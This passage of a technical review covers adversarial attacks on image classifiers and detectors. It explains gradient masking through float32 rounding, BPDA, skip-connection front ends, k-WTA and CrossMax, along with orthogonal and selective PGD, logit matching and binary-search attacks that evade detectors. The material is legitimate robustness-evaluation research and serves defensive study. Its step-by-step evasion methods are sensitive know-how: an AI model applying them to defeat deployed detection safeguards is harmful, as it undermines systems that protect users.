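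### Gradients that round to zero

Neural networks usually run on 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven significant digits. Take a classifier with two classes, and let $m$ be the true class's logit minus the other one. The softmax formula, which turns logits into probabilities, gives the true class

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The smallest 32-bit floating-point number above 1 is $1+2^{-23}$. When $e^{-m}$ is less than half of $2^{-23}$, the sum $1+e^{-m}$ rounds to 1, so $p$ is computed as exactly 1. This happens once the margin $m$ exceeds $24\ln 2$, or about 17.

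The cross-entropy loss is $-\ln p$, and its slope with respect to the margin is $p-1$. At a margin of 10 the slope is −0.000045. At 17 it should be about −0.00000004, but the computer gets zero. If the network's only output is the margin, the gradient is then zero at every pixel and PGD does not change the input. If the margin is above 17 everywhere within the perturbation budget, PGD with 50 random restarts only tries 50 samples of random noise.

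A network with two separate logits keeps a nonzero gradient up to a larger margin. Its gradient has a component of $p-1$ for the true class and another of $1-p$ for the wrong one, and the software calculates the second directly from $e^{-m}$. Because 32-bit numbers can get much closer to 0 than to 1, that component stays nonzero until the margin reaches roughly 87 to 104, depending on how the hardware treats the smallest numbers. Between 17 and that point the attack still moves, but its steps only raise the wrong logit and take no account of the true one. An output of exactly [1, 0], like that of the ballot classifiers in the first section, means that both components are zero.

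The usual remedy is to maximise the wrong logit minus the true one. The slope of this loss with respect to the margin is −1, whether the margin is 5 or 200. *Strength in Numbers* (2018), a study of classifier ensembles, used the logit margin in case the softmax was hiding gradients, and doubled the number of PGD steps until accuracy stopped falling. *Busting the Paper Ballot* used a similar loss from AutoAttack for its ballot classifiers, but had to adapt it because the standard form needs a third logit and the classifiers have only two classes. Before the change, the convolutional classifiers had seemed to withstand even attacks with no limit on the perturbation, which is impossible. The masking came from ordinary training, not from any attempt to defend the models, and according to the paper, no earlier case like it was known.

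Earlier cases came from defences. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that its method cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% and shrank gradients by factors of up to $10^{30}$. The method divides a network's logits by a "temperature" during training but not afterwards, so with a temperature of 100, a margin of 1 in training becomes 100 in use. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, explains that the probabilities of the losing classes then round to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the softmax inputs again and made two other small changes. Their attack made the network output a wrong digit of their choice on 96.4% of MNIST images.

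Rounding can also spoil a gradient before it reaches zero. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, multiply the logits by a factor $c$ before computing the cross-entropy loss, and bound the relative error in the main part of the gradient by

$$\frac{\eta}{\left|\,c\,(1-p_c)\,\nabla_x(z_2-z_1)\right|}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the rounding limit ($2^{-23}$ for 32-bit numbers), $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two highest logits, and $p_c$ is the top class's probability after rescaling. An earlier method chose $c$ so that the gap between the two logits was always 1. Yu and colleagues instead choose the gap $t$ that makes the bound smallest. With two classes, the denominator is proportional to $t/(1+e^t)$, which peaks at a gap of about 1.28. Rescaling to this gap gives the top class a probability of about 78%, even if the classifier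 was extremely confident. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this loss produced stronger attacks than plain cross-entropy and the common logit-based losses.

One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined passed its outputs through a redundant step, $\log(\exp(y))$. This is mathematically equal to $y$, but computing it made the gradients unstable. Removing the step was enough to break the defence.

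### Replacing a part on the backward pass

Changing the loss does not help if a component inside the model has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying a photograph. Values of 116, 117 and 118 all become 112, so the derivative there is zero. It is also zero at almost every random starting point.

Athalye and colleagues deal with this by *backward pass differentiable approximation*, or BPDA. A network computes its output in a forward pass, one layer after another, and its gradient in a backward pass that multiplies the layers' derivatives in reverse order. BPDA keeps the real component on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it uses the derivative of a smooth function that resembles the component. For rounding, the natural choice is $g(x)=x$, whose derivative is 1. If the gradient from the rest of the network points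 towards a higher red value, PGD now moves the value from 117 to 119 and then to 121, which the defence rounds to 128 instead of 112, so the classifier's input changes.

Each step is slightly off, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Limiting the substitution to the backward pass also matters. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function on both passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

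The approximation fails when the substitute doesn't resemble the component closely enough. Diffusion-based purifiers such as DiffPure are a common example. Computing exact gradients through a purifier takes a lot of time and memory, so the BPDA attack described in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) treats the purifier as if it returned the image unchanged. The gradient therefore leaves out the very changes the purifier is designed to make. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu attribute part of these defences' reported robustness to inaccurate gradients.

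*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) compared BPDA's approximate gradients with exact ones on BaRT, a defence that applies randomly chosen image transformations. It used a version of BaRT with only the 21 differentiable transformations and tested two approximations, one from neural networks trained to imitate the transformations and one that treated them as the identity. The imitation gradients gave a weaker attack than the exact ones. A failed BPDA attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and restarts add little evidence because every run uses the same bad approximation.

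### The front end with a skip connection

Exact gradients are not always the better choice. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found a model whose gradients are nearly useless even though every component is differentiable and the software computes the derivatives correctly.

They put a small convolutional network, the front end, before an ordinary trained classifier. A skip connection adds the front end's input to its output, so the front end only has to learn a correction to the image. They froze the classifier and trained the front end on attacked images for about one epoch (one pass through the training data) at a low learning rate. The trained front end hardly changes the image, and accuracy on clean images stays about the same.

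The main test was 50 steps of PGD with five restarts, under an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The table gives accuracies for classifiers with the front end attached. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer.

| Classifier and dataset | Clean images | PGD, 5 restarts | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | PGD bypassing the front end |
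|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 97% | 96% | 85% | 1% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 68% | 65% | 48% | 2% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70% | 68% | 28% | 2% | 0% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 82% | 79% | 48% | 21% | 0% |

Without the front end, standard PGD reduced the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's accuracy from 91% to 0%. Boytsov and colleagues do not report results for a single start, but accuracy after one start must lie between clean accuracy and accuracy after five starts. The restart gap for the classifiers with the front end is therefore at most 1 to 3 percentage points. The samples were small (500 CIFAR images and 200 from ImageNet), but sampling error is tiny compared with a difference of 88 points.

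The bypass is a form of BPDA. The front end returns almost the same image, so the attacker ignores it and computes the gradient of the plain classifier at the current image. This attack used ten steps per run, a fifth as many as the failed PGD attack.

A toy function shows how a component can leave an image almost unchanged and still ruin its gradients. Suppose the front end turned each pixel value $x$ into

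$$f(x)=x+0.1\sin(100x).$$

The function $x+0.1\sin(100x)$ never changes a value by more than a tenth of a level, but its slope, $1+10\cos(100x)$, swings between −9 and 11 several times within each level. The gradient has the wrong sign at about 47% of points. A random restart lands elsewhere on the same ripple and does no better. Treating the slope as 1 gives the right direction for any step larger than the ripple. Boytsov and colleagues do not say why their front end masks gradients, so this function only illustrates one possible cause.

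They give three signs of masking besides the results in the table. First, as they raised the perturbation budget, accuracy under attack fell much more slowly than for ordinary adversarially trained models. It stayed above zero even at a budget of 1 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, where the attacker can replace the photograph with any other image. Second, a version of PGD that estimates slopes from small differences in the output left 5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, compared with 88% for standard PGD. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with no front end, standard PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 42% accuracy compared with 53% for the slope-estimating version. Third, they checked the gradients during attacks for numerical faults. None were infinite or undefined, and only 10–30% were smaller than 0.01, so rounding is an unlikely cause.

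The square-patch search, which follows no gradient, broke nearly all of the single CIFAR models. It did much worse when Boytsov and colleagues combined three front-end models using new random weights for each query. Against an ensemble of three CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s, the search left 74% accuracy, while the bypass left 3%. A similar ensemble, with backbones adversarially trained at a budget of 2/255, kept 90.8% accuracy under the full AutoAttack but only 18.2% when the attack images came from the backbones alone. AutoAttack worked well on random ensembles of three different architectures without front ends, so randomness alone was not enough to defeat it. The front end blocked the gradient attacks and the random weights blocked the search, so a model can pass both kinds of test and still have almost no robustness.

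The paper appeared in a journal in August 2025. The journal version reports that the recipe worked on all three datasets and several architectures "without a single failure case". It states that its main aim is to expose AutoAttack's weaknesses, and it adds a discussion of whether random ensembles could be a practical defence.

### Discontinuous activations and gradient smoothing

The front end masks gradients by accident. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to do it on purpose. An activation function is the simple operation a network applies to each layer's outputs. Theirs keeps the $k$ largest outputs in a layer and sets the rest to zero:

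$$\phi_k(\mathbf{y})_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } \mathbf{y},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a layer outputs (0.90, 0.70, 0.69) and $k=2$. The next layer receives (0.90, 0.70, 0). If a tiny change to the photograph raises the third output to 0.71, the next layer receives (0.90, 0, 0.71) instead. Two of its inputs have jumped by about 0.7, and the gradient did not reflect this in advance because the third output was set to zero until it overtook the second. Such swaps are frequent in a network with thousands of outputs per layer.

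Tramèr and colleagues plotted the gap between the true class's logit and the next highest along a random direction, up to a change of only 0.1% in the input. The gap stayed roughly level between jumps. The gradient describes the slope of the current plateau but not where the next one lies. They ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

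The original evaluation used no restarts. Tramèr and colleagues note that repetitions can often cut accuracy by 10% or more. Restarts might have done so here, since each new start is another chance to land on a bad plateau, so the gap for this defence may not have been especially small. But more starts of the same kind would have been an inefficient way to find out how fragile the defence was.

What worked was to smooth the surface. Instead of asking how the loss changes at $x$, the attacker asks how its average over a cloud of nearby points changes as the cloud moves. For random noise $\delta$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the slope of that average is

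$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\delta[L(x+\delta)]\approx\frac{1}{\sigma^2M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\delta_j\left[L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)\right].$$

Each pair of opposite points shows which side has the higher loss, and the sum tends to point towards higher loss. Suppose the photograph has a red value of 120, and the loss is 0 below 123 and 1 at 123 or above. The ordinary gradient at 120 is zero. With noise of 8 levels, the average loss is 0.35 at 120 and 0.40 at 121, so the smoothed slope correctly points upwards.

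Averaging the ordinary gradients at the same points would not work in this example, since every one of them is zero. The formula that Tramèr and colleagues print does average gradients, but they describe the attack as a black-box one that estimates gradients from finite differences, which would use only loss values, as above. The distinction matters for anyone copying the attack. Averaged gradients remove noise from slopes that exist, while differences in the loss also register jumps. (The averaging in the previous section was over a model's own random choices at one image, whereas this averages over different images.)

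Using 20,000 noisy copies at each of 100 steps, and noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, the attack reduced the standard version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 13.1% to 0%, and the adversarially trained version's from 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone normally leaves far higher accuracy, so the new activation had made the model less robust. The attack needs about two million noisy copies per image. Running the 400-step attack with 5,000 restarts would have taken as many gradient computations, but it would still have followed the slopes of single plateaus.

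Xiao and colleagues had also tested attacks built on a separately trained copy of the network, and called these the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because such attacks usually work on fewer than half of images unless the copy's internals are very similar to the original's, so they cannot disprove a claim of less than about 50% robustness. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch software library, now uses the defence as an example and describes it as hiding adversarial examples instead of removing them.

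### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" re-evaluation

The classifier in the first section whose AutoAttack accuracy was at least 50 points too high combines several of these difficulties. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) shrink each image to several resolutions, add noise, small shifts and colour changes, and stack the results into one input. They then take a prediction from each of many layers in the network, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car often doesn't change the predictions from earlier layers.

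A procedure called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each predictor's highest logit from all of that predictor's logits, then subtracts each class's highest value across the predictors from all of that class's values, and then takes the median, or the $k$-th highest value, for each class. This prevents any single overconfident layer from determining the result.

The same step makes the gradient hard to follow. If three layers end up with values of −4, −2 and −1 for "cat", the median is −2, so the gradient of that last step passes only through the second layer. Once the attack pushes that layer's value above −1, the third layer becomes the median and the gradient passes through it instead. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, and describe the attacker's position as "cat-and-mouse-like".

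They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. They also showed that attacks on the model produce images people can recognise as the target class, and hypothesised that a model with this property will be robust.

The re-evaluation by Zhang and colleagues first appeared as *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). Their plots of the loss around individual images showed a jagged surface, caused by the model's randomness and its way of combining predictions. They also ran a unit test, in which they altered the model so that adversarial examples were certain to exist and checked whether the attack found them. The attack passed only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real model were weak evidence that the model was robust.

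In the attack described in the first section, Zhang and colleagues replaced the CrossMax component. On CIFAR-10 the full attack left 11% accuracy, compared with 62% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100 it left 14%, compared with 48%. Their AutoAttack figure for CIFAR-10 is below the published 72% because they tested a smaller demonstration model.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, measures the budget error in their first version, which reported accuracies close to zero. The total change was about 16 levels after two rounds of the attack and 31 after four, and it could reach 160 after 20. The corrected figures above come from attacks that stay within the budget.

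Fort also attacked a stronger version of the model within the proper budget and found a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. He argues that some of the successful attacks also change what people see. A lecture audience, given a short list of classes, mostly agreed with the model that an attacked image of a house was a road and that one of the sea was a mountain. Two images are weak evidence, but they raise a fair question about whether a perturbation of 8/255 is always too small to affect human perception. The two sides disagree less than they appear to about the model's robustness, because Fort's own attack also seems to leave its accuracy well below the 48% that AutoAttack had suggested.

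This example also weakens an argument from the worked case. Tramèr and colleagues took it as a good sign that attacks on the asymmetrical detectors produced images resembling the target class. Attacks on this model also produce such images, yet attacks using its gradients still missed most of the adversarial examples.

### What carries over to detectors

None of these studies measured a restart gap on a detector, so the accuracies above do not apply to detectors. Neural-network detectors use the same arithmetic and kinds of layers as the models studied, so the same mechanisms apply to them.

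Rounding affects some detectors more than others. If a detector converts its logit $z$ into a score $s$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means "adversarial", a logit of 20 gives a score that rounds to exactly 1. The slope, $s(1-s)$, is then zero, so an attacker trying to lower the score gets no usable gradient from any start in that region. If 1 means "natural" instead, a strongly rejected photograph with a logit of −20 has a score of about 0.000000002. The slope is tiny but not zero, and PGD uses only its sign. Attacking the logit avoids the problem in both cases. Yin and colleagues did this, so rounding in the final score does not explain the small gaps they found.

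A purifier or other front end placed before both a classifier and a detector can mask the gradients of both. The attacker can bypass it in the same way, but must test the finished images on the complete system, including that component. Changes that cause a misclassification may still leave traces that the detector picks up, and a gradient computed without the front end does not reflect them.

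## Attacks that must fool a classifier and its detector together

A system with a detector is hard to attack even when all its gradients are accurate. The attacker needs one image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts, and changes that help with one goal often hurt the other. Most attacks add the two goals into a single loss, and minimising it can lead to an image that meets only one of them. Restarting from random points with the same loss may then fail in the same way every time.

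### Why a weighted sum can fail from every start

Let $f$ be the classifier, and let $g$ be a detector that accepts an image if its score is below zero. The attacker wants an $x'$ such that

$$f(x')\neq y,\qquad g(x')<0,\qquad D(x,x')\le\epsilon.$$

Without a detector, PGD can maximise the classifier's loss with the perturbation budget as its only constraint, which is easy to enforce by projection. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that with a detector, whichever goal PGD maximises, the other becomes a constraint that no simple projection can enforce. Attacks usually maximise the classifier's loss minus $\lambda g(x')$ instead, where the weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of evading the detector.

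A made-up example with two pixel values shows what can go wrong. The attacker changes a value on the dog's ear by $u$ levels and one on its nose by $v$ levels, each by at most 8. The classifier answers "cat" if its margin $m=u-2$ is above zero, and the detector's score is $g=3u-v-4$. The unchanged photograph has $m=-2$ and $g=-4$, so the system accepts it as a dog. With $v=8$, any $u$ between 2 and 4 gives a successful attack. The weighted sum is

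$$m-\lambda g=(1-3\lambda)\,u+\lambda v+\text{constant}.$$

| Weight | Where PGD ends | Margin | Detector score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ below 1/3 | u = 8, v = 8 | 6 | 12 | "Cat", rejected |
| λ above 1/3 | u = −8, v = 8 | −10 | −36 | "Dog", accepted |

For each of these weights, the sum has a single maximum, and PGD reaches it from every starting point, so the restart gap in the final images is zero. At a weight of exactly 1/3, the sum does not depend on $u$, and a random start succeeds if its $u$ lies between 2 and 4, which has a probability of one in eight.

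Bryniarski and colleagues call this *perturbation waste*. At the first corner, the classifier's margin is 6 although anything above zero would do, and the surplus has pushed the detector's score far over the limit. Real loss surfaces curve, so some weights may work, but the attacker doesn't know them in advance. The right weight can also differ between photographs and change during an attack.

Some runs in the example do pass through the successful region. With a low weight, a run that starts at $u=-8$ and $v=8$ crosses it on the way to $u=8$. If the steps are small enough, an evaluator can find the success by checking every image along the path against the whole system, as was also necessary for the asymmetrical detectors.

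### The 2017 study of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner built a different combined loss to study ten detectors from seven papers. Three of the detectors were neural networks trained to recognise adversarial examples, three used principal component analysis, two used other statistical tests, and two blurred the image or randomised the network. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured the average $L_2$ size of the smallest successful change instead of setting a budget.

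Their loss treats "detected" as an extra class. The combined model keeps the classifier's own logits $z_1,\dots,z_N$ and adds one more. If $d$ is the detector's logit, positive for suspicious images, the added logit is

$$z_{\text{detected}}=(1+d)\cdot\max_{k} z_k.$$

Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 5, for "cat". If $d=0.4$, the extra class gets a logit of 7 and wins, so the combined model answers "detected". If $d=-0.2$, the extra class gets 4 and the answer is "cat". An ordinary attack that makes the combined model answer "cat" has therefore beaten both the classifier and the detector. (This requires the highest logit to be positive, the condition that broke down when Yin and colleagues reused the idea.)

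Carlini and Wagner first attacked each classifier as if it had no detector. Six of the ten detectors did much worse against this attack than their papers had suggested. A detector that reads the classifier's inner layers had caught 99% of simple attacks, but it caught only 81% of the stronger ones, while wrongly rejecting 28% of clean images.

They then attacked each detector with full knowledge of it. Five of the detectors made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two made it noticeably harder, but only on simple data. The table gives some of the results.

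| Detector and dataset | Caught when the attack ignores it | Average change needed, without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an "adversarial" class, MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network, MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Randomised network (dropout), MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

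The adaptive attack succeeded on every image against the first two detectors. To simulate an attacker without access to the trained detector, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one copy of the retrained classifier on each half, and used one copy to attack the other. This worked 98% of the time, so keeping the trained model secret would have given little protection.

Carlini and Wagner almost failed to defeat the dropout detector, which runs the image through the network 30 times, switching off random units each time, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. When they included this variation in their extra-class loss, the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They attributed this to the scale of the loss. The detector computes the variation from probabilities, whose size can change by orders of magnitude during an attack, so no single weight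 could balance the loss against the size of the change to the image.

Carlini and Wagner then dropped the detector's score from the loss. They fixed several random versions of the network and searched for an image that all of them would label "cat". If every version gives the same answer, their outputs vary little. This attack fooled the classifier and evaded the detector 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the change to the image had to be about five times larger than without the detector, though it was still invisible, and Carlini and Wagner considered this defence the only one of the ten they had not completely broken. An evaluator who had stopped after the first adaptive attack would have reported a 60% detection rate.

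### Selective and orthogonal PGD

Designing a new loss for each detector takes skill and time. Bryniarski and colleagues instead changed PGD's update step so that it optimises one goal at a time. Their attack picks a target class $t$ and tries to lower both the classifier's loss for $t$, whose gradient is $a$, and the detector's score, whose gradient is $b$.

*Selective PGD* moves along $-a$ when the classifier's answer is not "cat", and along $-b$ when it is. It needs no weight, and it takes no steps to fool a classifier that is already fooled. The multi-targeted attack on the asymmetrical detectors switched between goals in much the same way.

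In the two-pixel example, selective PGD with steps of one level succeeds, but slowly. Three steps take $u$ to 3 and change the label to "cat", with a detector score of 5. The next step lowers the detector's score by reducing $u$ and raising $v$, which turns the label back to "dog". The attack then has to raise $u$ again, and it alternates between these two steps until it reaches $u=3$ and $v=6$ after 15 steps. Six of the 15 steps change the label back to "cat".

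*Orthogonal PGD* avoids most of this by removing from each gradient the part that lies along the other:

$$a_\perp=a-\frac{a\cdot b}{b\cdot b}\,b,\qquad b_\perp=b-\frac{a\cdot b}{a\cdot a}\,a.$$

The attack moves along $-a_\perp$ until the label is "cat", and along $-b_\perp$ after that. Since $a_\perp\cdot b=0$, a small step along $-a_\perp$ leaves the detector's score almost unchanged.

In the example, raising the margin $u-2$ lowers the classifier's loss, so $a=(-1,0)$. The detector's gradient is $b=(3,-1)$. Then $a\cdot b=-3$ and $b\cdot b=10$, which gives

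$$a_\perp=(-1,0)+0.3\,(3,-1)=(-0.1,\,-0.3).$$

The attack therefore moves in the direction $(0.1, 0.3)$, raising the nose value three levels for every level it raises the ear value. At $u=2.5$ and $v=7.5$ the margin is 0.5 and the detector's score is still −4, so both goals are met within the budget. The weighted-sum attack could not find this point because it continued after the label had changed.

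Ordinary $L_\infty$ PGD takes the sign of the gradient, which in this attack would turn $(0.1, 0.3)$ into $(1, 1)$ and raise the detector's score by 2 at each step. Rescaling the step to a standard length instead keeps its direction. By the usual notation, the paper's projection formula has the two gradients the wrong way round. Taken literally, it gives a multiple of the original gradient, although the text makes clear that the step should be orthogonal to the other gradient.

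Orthogonal steps preserve the other goal only approximately on a curved surface. If the two gradients are exactly opposite, the projection is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. If they are nearly opposite, the projection is small and may be mostly noise.

### Results on four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tested four published detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- The *honeypot* defence plants patterns in the classifier during training that attacks tend to find. It rejects images whose internal activations resemble those the patterns cause.
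- *Dense-layer analysis* trains a second network on the activations of the classifier's dense layers.
- The *sensitivity inconsistency* detector compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier, which sees a transformed version of the image.
- The *steganalysis* detector looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels, a method borrowed from the search for hidden messages.

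The honeypot detector looked good against a one-step attack that ignored it. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 6%, but the detector's AUC was 0.994.

The next table shows the share of attacks that made the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong class and also evaded the detector. In each pair, the first figure is for a detector threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of clean images, and the second is for one that wrongly rejects 50%. The smaller budget is 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 2.6 of 255 levels.

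| Detector | Highest success in the original paper | Orthogonal, budget 0.01 | Selective, budget 0.01 | Orthogonal, 8/255 | Selective, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100%, 93% | 99.8%, 50.5% | 100%, 92% | 99.6%, 62.8% |
| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13% | 37.4%, 16.3% | 83%, 44.1% | 100%, 71.8% | 100%, 86.5% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1%, 76.6% | 91.1%, 49.1% | 100%, 98.4% | 100%, 88.6% |
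| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8%, 54% | not run | 100%, 62% | not run |

With perturbations of up to 8/255 and a 5% false-positive rate, all four detectors are useless. Even a defender who rejected half of all clean images would stop fewer than half of the attacks. The attack also had to make the classifier output one particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error.

Selective PGD did more than twice as well as orthogonal PGD against dense-layer analysis at the smaller budget, but orthogonal PGD usually did better at the stricter threshold. An evaluator should therefore run both and keep every success.

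The table compares the new steps with the attacks in the original papers, not with a carefully tuned weighted sum, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from those steps. For the steganalysis detector, Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the final stage with a small neural network trained on the same pixel statistics. They showed that those statistics are easy to imitate, but they did not attack the exact published system. For the honeypot and dense-layer detectors, the original researchers confirmed that the adversarial examples worked.

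### Matching the logits of a clean image

Switching between goals cannot help if the classifier's part of the loss produces images that the detector is built to recognise. Tramèr and colleagues found this problem in *The Odds are Odd*, a 2019 detector by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann. It adds random noise to an image and measures how far the predicted class's lead over each other class falls. If the classifier says "cat", the statistic for another class $i$ is

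$$\underbrace{z_{\text{cat}}(x)-z_i(x)}_{\text{lead without noise}}-\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[z_{\text{cat}}(x+\delta)-z_i(x+\delta)\right]}_{\text{average lead with noise}}.$$

The detector rejects the image if any of these falls is too large. Here are some made-up leads over "dog", for a detector that allows a fall of 2:

| Image labelled "cat" | Lead without noise | Lead with noise | Fall |
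|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph of a cat | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Dog photograph after PGD | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Dog photograph after PGD averaged over noise | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Dog photograph after a smallest-change attack | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |

PGD makes the new label's lead over the other labels as large as it can, so noise can reduce that lead by a large amount. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label back. Roth and colleagues had tried averaging PGD's gradient over the noise, which makes the new label more stable but still produces an abnormally large lead. More restarts of PGD would tend to produce more images with the same flaw, because PGD's objective favours a larger lead.

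A successful attack needs a lead of ordinary size that survives noise as well as a clean image's does. Tramèr and colleagues got one by copying a real example. They picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

$$\lVert z(x')-z(x_t)\rVert_2^2.$$

If the dog photograph ends up with the same logits as a clean photograph of a cat, the classifier will label it a cat with a typical level of confidence. Matching the logits therefore gives the attack one objective for fooling both the classifier and the detector, much like the loss that beat the dropout detector.

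Roth and colleagues claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The logit-matching attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A version of the detector that combined ten sources of noise caught 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the matching objective over the noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the detector's rejection rate on clean images.

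Matching depends on small changes to an image being able to reproduce another image's logits. Tramèr and colleagues expect it to work poorly against an adversarially trained classifier, because small changes rarely do this there. They did not determine how good the detector would be with such a classifier.

### A four-term loss and a missing sign

*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) makes it still harder to write a single loss, because its detector runs an attack of its own. It accepts an image only if the image passes two checks:

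1. Small random noise hardly changes the classifier's predictions.
2. A gradient attack can change the label within a set number of steps.

The second check, the step check, treats it as evidence that an image is genuine if an attack can quickly push the image over a decision boundary. Classifiers usually have this weakness on clean images, even though those images are stable under noise. An adversarial example just past the boundary should fail the noise check, and one far past it should fail the step check.

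Hu and colleagues designed an adaptive attack with the loss $\lambda L_1+L_2+L_3+L_4$. The first term makes the classifier wrong, the second keeps the prediction stable under noise, and the last two, which needed approximate gradients, keep the image close to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that PGD could satisfy all four terms at once, and suspected that the first dominated so much that the others hardly affected the result.

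Another clue in the published results was that, at one budget, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% with a loss based on the logit margin. These losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other. Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that it implemented PGD with the raw gradient instead of the gradient's sign. The cross-entropy gradient can be near 1 in size when the classifier is undecided and 0.00001 or less when it is confident, so with the same step size the attack could move 100,000 times less on a confident classifier. Extra random starts would have helped little if the classifier was equally confident at those points.

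Hu and colleagues told Tramèr and colleagues that they had intentionally left the sign function out of PGD. Their detector used the same version of PGD to count steps to the decision boundary, so the count was a poor measure of distance to it. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have been stronger with the usual version.

Their final attack avoids the combined loss altogether. It first runs 100 steps of ordinary PGD to get an adversarial example $x'$ in which the classifier is very confident, then searches the straight line between it and the original photograph:

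$$x_\alpha=\alpha x'+(1-\alpha)x.$$

If $x_\alpha$ is stable under noise but too far from the boundary, the search moves towards the original. If it is close enough but unstable, the search moves towards $x'$. Either move halves the remaining range. If $x_\alpha$ fails both checks, the attack starts again with a new $x'$.

Halving mattered because the successful stretch of the line could be tiny. Tramèr and colleagues had first tried 1,000 values of $\alpha$ and sometimes missed that stretch, since the value they needed could be below 0.0001. Fourteen halvings reach that precision. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples on either.

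### Training detectors on the stronger attacks

Defenders can respond by training detectors on these attacks. RADAR, the method in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains the detector on a mixture of clean images and images made by orthogonal PGD. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper tested it with six network architectures, using a perturbation budget of 16/255, 100 steps and a step size of 0.03.

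Before this training, the detectors had learned only from ordinary PGD examples. They had an AUC of 1.00 against ordinary PGD, but orthogonal and selective PGD broke nearly all of them. The next table shows averages over the six architectures at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Dataset | AUC under orthogonal PGD, before | After | Attack success, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 84% | 1% |
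| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |

Selective PGD gave almost the same results. RADAR also compares well with earlier detectors. Under orthogonal PGD at a budget of 8/255, it has a robust accuracy of 99.8%, compared with 89.8% for ContraNet, a detector that reconstructs the image and compares the result with the original. The honeypot, dense-layer and sensitivity detectors have 0%. (Those last figures match the success rates of Bryniarski and colleagues subtracted from 100%, so they are probably not new tests.)

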